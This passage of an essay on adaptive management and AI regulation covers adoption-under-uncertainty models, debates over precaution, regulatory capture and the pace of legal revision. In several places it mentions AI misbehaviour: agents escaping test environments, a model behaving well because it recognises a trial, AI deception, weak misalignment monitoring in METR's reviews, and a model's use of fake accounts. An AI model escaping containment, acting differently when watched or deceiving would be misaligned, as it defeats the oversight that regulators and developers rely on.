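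$$\frac{\mu(t)}{1-\mu(t)} = \frac{\mu(0)}{1-\mu(0)}\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

The best adoption path starts slowly and speeds up only when society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Counterintuitively, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) also find that a faster-improving technology calls for slower adoption if the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity. This is because faster improvement raises the potential harm, while a short delay gives up little compared with the growth still to come.

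How much we can learn from a quiet period depends heavily on $\lambda$. Suppose the initial chance of a disaster is 20%. If such disasters take ten years to appear on average, ten quiet years lower the estimate to about 8%. If they take a century on average, the same ten years lower it only to about 18%.

In this model a quiet year teaches the same amount whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. Acemoglu and Lensman adopted this assumption mostly for simplicity. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaced it with learning by use. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that the harm shows up in the first period equals the share of possible adoption, $x$, that takes place in it. Adoption brings a benefit $b$ per unit, and a larger damage $d$ if AI turns out to be harmful, which has probability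 $\mu$. If a planner can withdraw AI afterwards, full adoption is best whenever

$$\mu < \frac{(1+\delta)\,b}{d+\delta b}$$

where $\delta$ is the weight on the second period. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs give a plus.) Say the damage is three times the benefit and $\delta$ is 0.9. A planner who can't learn should then adopt only if the chance of harm is below 33%. One who learns by use should adopt at anything up to 49%.

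Under irreversibility, the value of learning is instead proportional to $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the chance of discovering the harm and $1-x$ is the part of the economy not yet committed. A planner who adopts fully in the first period is certain to discover any harm but can no longer act on the discovery. An optimistic planner should therefore hold back somewhat, while a pessimistic one may still want a little adoption to find out whether the pessimism is justified.

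Gans leaves catastrophic risk aside and assumes that damage is proportional to use, so adoption at 1% of full scale does 1% of the damage. That seems reasonable for misinformation or lost jobs, but not for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because a single user may be enough. He also assumes that the only drawback of laboratory testing is the time it takes, and the escaped agents are evidence against that.

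For ordinary harms, though, Gans is probably right that the evidence comes from public use. He points out that laboratories find direct effects but miss those that emerge as people adjust. A social media algorithm, for example, can look innocuous in a short trial and change behaviour once it is widely used. By contrast, AISI could measure how well a model breaks into a simulated network without waiting for criminals to try it, although such a test does not show what attackers will do with that ability. Learning therefore needs public exposure mostly for diffuse social harms, where limited exposure is often tolerable, and less for the technical abilities that would be worst to discover in public.

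### Whether waiting is safe

Strong precaution treats not acting as the safe choice. Walters thought it was often a mistake to assume that a sound baseline exists. In the Everglades, keeping the existing flow might be bad for the wading birds, but restoring the natural flow could threaten the endangered Snail Kite, which had done well in one of the regulated pools. Walters answered concerns about sensitive species by comparing the risks of the experiment with those of the default policy, which were often just as uncertain.

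Holly Doremus, a professor of environmental law at Berkeley, also notes in *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem* that gaps in knowledge can paralyse managers who would rather be passive than risk making things worse. She wants managers to work out whether what they could learn is worth the added cost before deciding to experiment, and she wants outside experts to review that analysis for large programs.

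Withholding an AI model also harms people if the model would have found a treatment or a security flaw in time. Winter and Bullock add that research would continue in authoritarian states, and that powerful AI might prevent a war or a pandemic. These are fair objections to a ban that considers the risks of releasing AI but not of withholding it, but they don't show that approving a model too late is as bad as approving it too early. A government that waits too long can usually still approve the model later, although too late for some of the people it would have helped, whereas it can't undo the publication of a model's weights.

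Kolt and colleagues make the best case for acting early, because their argument doesn't require proof of safety. When a harm spreads exponentially, delay multiplies it, while the burden of early action often grows only linearly. They compare this to an epidemic, in which closing a border does the most good before anyone has complete information and may do very little afterwards. If a harm doubles every week, ten weeks of delay make it about a thousand times larger, while ten weeks of extra safeguards are about ten times as burdensome as one.

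The argument depends on the harm spreading like that, and Kolt and colleagues say that regulators should check how closely an AI system is connected to others. It also slightly understates the drawbacks of acting early. Extra safeguards may well impose a fixed burden each week, but halting a line of medical research can delay everything that would have built on it. Even so, intervening on the basis of interim test results is a form of weak precaution that still allows regulators to revise the rule when the final results arrive.

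### Trial without error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known attack on strong precaution shortly after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) objected to a rule that would forbid trials without a guarantee against error. He argued that people learn by making mistakes and correcting them, and that such a rule would have ruled out the steam engine. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so existing dangers remain uncorrected.

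He was equally impatient with people who assess a risk and then decide to be conservative about it. A proper assessment already weighs each outcome by how bad it is, so adding caution at the end counts the same concern twice. This is a good objection to many loose appeals to prudence, but it doesn't apply to the limit of 1 in 500 in the table above, which is an ordinary expected value with no extra caution added.

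Wildavsky also remarked that the second generation of a technology can't learn from the first if the first is never built. In the worst AI outcomes, the first generation would be built, but there would be no second generation to learn from it.

Wildavsky still wanted society to guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and to rely on resilience, the capacity to recover from the unexpected, for the rest. Resilience in turn depended on variety. He defended nuclear power partly because it was one energy source among several, and said he would want to limit it if it looked likely to dominate. AI has little of this variety because a few models dominate. In his later book *Searching for Safety*, he again accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argues that resilience is usually the better strategy.

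### Small failures and large ones

One of two serious ways out of the conflict is to learn about irreversible harms from reversible things. This is Walters's advice from the Hudson, and it has counterparts in AI. A developer can offer a model from its own servers for a year before deciding whether to publish the weights. Researchers can study small accidents and near misses, including the escapes from test environments. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans similarly prefers small-scale experiments to a pause, while the damage can still be limited.

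The greater the loss from failure, the more bad policies the substitute has to catch. Suppose it catches a share $c$ of the policies that would fail and never rejects a good one. If a manager starts at even odds and the policy passes, the odds of failure fall to $1-c$ to 1. Going ahead is worthwhile if those odds are below $2/L$, where $L$ is the loss from failure in years of yield. The substitute therefore has to catch more than 60% of bad policies if failure would halve the yield for ten years, and more than 99.8% if failure would lose a thousand years of yield.

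So this approach assumes that small failures have the same causes as large ones, and that nearly every large failure has a small precursor that someone will recognise. Walters had rejected a pilot study on the Fraser River because the most important effect would appear only at full scale. An AI model may also behave well in a small trial because it recognises the trial. The escaped agents gave useful warning about containment, but they are less informative about a model that waits until it has more to gain.

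The other response to this conflict is to rely less on prediction and prepare to absorb the damage. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity, and will spread through the economy over decades. They expect that organisations will not hand important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable in less important ones. A robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster, for example, would be shut down and redesigned long before it was given important work. They want better incident reporting, early warning systems and stronger defences at the targets of attacks.

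They also think drastic limits would backfire. If only a few companies were allowed to build powerful models, more applications would depend on each model, and a single flaw in a model would affect all the applications that use it. They cite the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that a system capable of a large failure will fail in small ways first, and slowly enough for people to respond. This is plausible for accidents in hospitals and banks, because cautious institutions control the pace of adoption. Attackers are not bound by such caution, though Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use the same tools to find their own weaknesses first. They describe deception by AI systems as an engineering problem. It is a bigger difficulty for their position than for most, because their safeguard is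 to move systems into higher-stakes uses after they have behaved well in low-stakes ones.

They also say that they are describing the median outcome, and a median forecast can't settle whether a risk is above or below 1 in 500. They answer that nobody can settle it, because AI has no useful record of similar cases and estimates of catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude. This is a problem for the table too, since a limit of 1 in 500 is little help to a regulator who can't tell 1 in 50 from 1 in 5,000. But even without a probability, the regulator can see that a reversible trial is better than an irreversible one with the same benefit.

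This problem affects one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendations. They favour cautiously promoting open releases, while admitting that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They also advise governments to be ready to change course if the evidence changes. Governments could then stop further releases, but the weights already published would stay in circulation.

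## Regulatory capture and the slowness of legal revision

Adaptive management assumes that the manager reads the results honestly and acts before they go out of date. But a regulator may come to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public, which is called regulatory capture, and even an honest regulator may act too slowly.

### Managers with something to lose

In ecology, the managers were mostly public agencies with no shareholders, yet Walters still found a good deal of self-interest among them. Agency staff commonly said they had to sound certain to keep their credibility with politicians. Fisheries scientists overstated their confidence because they expected that, if they gave a wide range of estimates for a fish stock, the fishing industry would press for the most optimistic one.

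Delay was often the rational choice for an official. A large policy change brings immediate complaints and risks embarrassment, while the harm from waiting comes later, and some problems go away by themselves. Even a short delay can leave the decision to a successor. Walters noted that calling for more research was always a convenient answer. Pressure for experiments came largely from outside the agencies, through courts and legislatures, although the agencies had most of the knowledge.

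*Adaptive Management in the Courts* (Ruhl and Fischman, 2010) found 31 US federal decisions on whether an agency's use of adaptive management was legal. The government lost more than half of them, though not always because of the adaptive part, and plaintiffs do fairly well in natural resource cases anyway. Agencies typically practised what Ruhl and Fischman call "a/m-lite", which, like the restoration programs Johnson and Pine describe, almost always lacks testable hypotheses. In one case, the Forest Service relaxed its limits on campfires in a high-altitude wilderness, despite evidence that problems were likely, on the grounds that it could monitor the effects and adjust later. The court rejected this reasoning. Another court upheld a plan for the National Elk Refuge, where the government promised to phase out winter feeding, a practice with strong local support, through a "structured framework"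 of criteria that the plan never described. In general, though, judges did not accept a promise to adapt as a substitute for showing that a plan would meet the legal standard.

Doremus warns that adaptive management can give an agency an excuse to put off unpopular limits on economic activity. When the science is uncertain, the agency can present its own judgement as what the science requires, and federal courts defer to agencies most on scientific questions. The technical meetings where managers review the data are also effectively closed to people who can't spare the time or hire experts. Doremus mostly sets these problems aside, because her analysis assumes that managers act in good faith.

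Biber (2013) argues in *Adaptive Management and the Future of Environmental Law* that the benefits of environmental law are spread over many people, while the costs fall on a few companies, which therefore have more reason to follow every decision. The more decisions there are, the harder it is for the public's representatives to keep up. Biber values fairly inflexible standards as a commitment made in advance, especially where people might otherwise get used to slightly worse conditions each year.

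### Evidence, lobbying and jobs

Companies can influence an AI regulator by controlling the evidence it uses, by lobbying each time it revises a rule, and by hiring its staff. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked about such influence in 17 interviews with AI policy experts, most of them in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Experts named agenda-setting, in which companies shape the problems and solutions policymakers consider, in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that keep out competitors. The interviews took place in early 2024, before any of the jurisdictions they discussed was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so they are better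 evidence of how capture might happen than of how often it does.

Control of evidence matters most for adaptive management, which depends on monitoring. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service surveys duck populations itself, but AI companies hold much of the best evidence about AI. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

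Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator with only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

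The next review had more access but disclosed less of its evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the plausible grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say when its findings depended on redacted material, but outsiders can't check those findings. The regulator would need its own right to see the evidence, and staff who could understand it.

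Public comments on proposed rules look less worrying. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information related to AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. So companies don't seem to be overwhelming agencies with technical material, at least in public comments. The study can't show what companies left out or what they told officials in private.

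A company can also benefit from a lack of evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demands for more evidence can work as a delaying tactic, as they did for the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They want early AI rules to focus on producing evidence, for example by making companies document and report risks. Some requests for evidence are sincere, so it helps to ask the person making the request which result would change their mind and when it could arrive.

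The Next Web reported in October 2026 on a leaked draft of a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would need no licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The court test would make it hard to act on early warnings, which is the main reason to monitor. But proposing a weak bill is not regulatory capture unless Congress passes it for the wrong reasons.

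The effect of staff moving between government and AI companies is harder to judge. Wei and colleagues give the example of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Several of their interviewees saw little problem yet in the United States, but others expected one as soon as rules took effect, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them. Frequent revision would probably make those people more valuable, since they would also know how the next revision was likely to go.

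Groups outside the AI industry also have an interest in the rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, media companies, the healthcare industry and many others. They might push a central regulator to restrict AI to protect those incomes, so a rule that became stricter at every revision could also be a sign of capture.

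### What would show capture

Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Both parts are difficult to establish. Their interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. This shows how varied the mechanisms are, but the researchers say they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

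A rule that matches what a company asked for isn't enough to show regulatory capture, because the company may have been right. The evidence would be better if the regulator had written down in advance which results would lead it to loosen the rule and which would lead it to tighten it. If it then loosened the rule after good results but left it alone after equally strong bad results, and had met mostly with companies in between, it would be reasonable to suspect capture. Full adaptive management creates such a record because it requires predictions and a decision rule. The looser versions that most AI proposals recommend would produce a much less complete record to check.

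### One contest or many

Companies can also capture a fixed rule when legislators first draft it, and the public may then be stuck with the result. This is a serious objection to Biber's preference for inflexible standards. Suppose companies have a 10% chance of getting the rule they want each time someone writes or revises it. If legislators write the rule once, it has a 10% chance of serving the companies for the next ten years. If a regulator rewrites it every year, the companies can expect to get the rule they want in one year out of ten, which is equally bad on average.

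They differ when a decision is irreversible. A company that wants permission to publish a model's weights has to win only once. Over ten annual decisions its chance of winning at least once is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

compared with 0.10 for a rule that legislators write once and leave alone.

The chance is also unlikely to stay at 10%. If Biber is right that public groups lose track of repeated decisions, it might rise to 30% after the first round. The companies would then get their way in about 2.8 years out of ten, and would almost certainly win at least once. An accident could instead draw public attention to the next revision, which could then reverse an earlier defeat. So the objection is a good one for ordinary rules that the public follows closely, but much weaker for permissions that nobody can take back.

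### The speed gap

In ecology, the managed system often responds more slowly than the law can be revised. Walters wrote that populations of fish, birds and mammals usually take at least a decade or two to show their full response to a policy. Doremus reports that scientists studying the Chesapeake Bay expected to wait at least nine years before they could recognise how changes in farming had affected its water. In such cases, a rule that takes three years to revise is not the main source of delay.

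Biber gives a rare ecological case of the opposite problem. The water at a beach can go from clean to contaminated in minutes, while the usual tests take one or two days. At Huntington Beach in California, up to 40% of the decisions about warning signs were wrong. One analysis he cites found that managers would have to update the signs at least every forty minutes to reduce the errors significantly, so better monitoring with the same delay would not have helped much.

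The European Union took more than five years to make its rules for general-purpose AI models enforceable. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, but the Commission could not evaluate those models itself, restrict their sale or fine their developers until 2 August 2026. The Next Web put the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amending a law may well be quicker than making a new one. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a five-year delay may also be tolerable for many uses. It would be far too long for the kind of harm Kolt and colleagues describe, which grows exponentially while regulators wait.

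The EU can move faster when it wants to postpone rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus. It would delay the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, with a later date for AI built into regulated products. The technical standards that companies needed were not ready, which was a fair reason for delay. Birhane and colleagues see the Commission's wish to simplify the Act as uncritical acceptance of industry demands. Either way, the proposal could not have responded to how the high-risk rules worked in practice, because they did not yet apply.

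Models improved considerably in the year between the start of the duties for general-purpose models and the start of the Commission's powers to enforce them. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Nobody can convert those points directly into risk. The units are arbitrary, and the index mixes skills that could be dangerous with harmless ones. Harm also depends on who can use a model and how well potential victims defend themselves. As AISI's network test suggested, a modest gain in hacking skill can matter enormously, while a similar gain in school mathematics might change the risk very little. But the index does show that a regulator writing rules in 2026 would be dealing with noticeably different models from those of 2024.

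### Delegated powers and triggers

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues against making AI law in a hurry. Lawmakers who rush to protect the public may expose it to regulatory capture, a subtler and longer-lasting danger. The risk is greater where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Large firms may promote standards that mirror their own practices, knowing that rivals with less money or different systems will struggle to comply.

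The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to distrust a standard drafted by one company, but a weaker reason to go slowly, because a slow process also gives lobbyists more time. The EU spent more than three years on the AI Act, and interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had used the negotiations to seek a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher computing threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced.

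Legislators can speed up revision by letting a regulator fill in or change the details of a law. The AI Act allows the Commission to amend some provisions, including the computing threshold, through delegated acts, without reopening the whole law. These acts take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The Act also relies on a code of practice, which tells developers of general-purpose models how they can comply and is easier to update than legislation. But companies took part in drafting the code, and Birhane and colleagues say that successive drafts weakened it until protections for human rights became optional. Delegation is faster mainly because it removes stages at which someone could object, which helps if the regulator is independent but does harm otherwise.

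A trigger removes some of that discretion. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train it, and extra duties then apply without a new vote for each model. Environmental agencies used the same idea in 2009, when they added biological triggers to their plan for Columbia River salmon so that a significant decline in the fish would start a rapid response.

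But someone has to judge whether a trigger has fired. Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If reasonable people can disagree about this, whoever makes that judgment still has a lot of discretion. A threshold in law would therefore need a definition that outsiders could apply and an independent body to apply it.

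A regulator could let safeguards tighten automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold, but require a public, reasoned decision to loosen them. This makes sense for permissions that nobody can take back, because one favourable meeting would no longer be enough for a company to get them. The drawback is that some safeguards would remain after the danger had passed, which might suit the industries that AI threatens. For reversible uses, a trigger that can also loosen rules automatically is probably better.

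Precise triggers work only for dangers that someone foresaw. A trigger based on training computation would not have covered Claude Mythos 5's use of fake accounts in July 2026, because the problem was not the amount of computation. A regulator with broad emergency powers could have stopped similar tests the next day, but it could also have accepted the company's assurance that the problem was fixed. Legislators can reduce that risk by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons and evidence.
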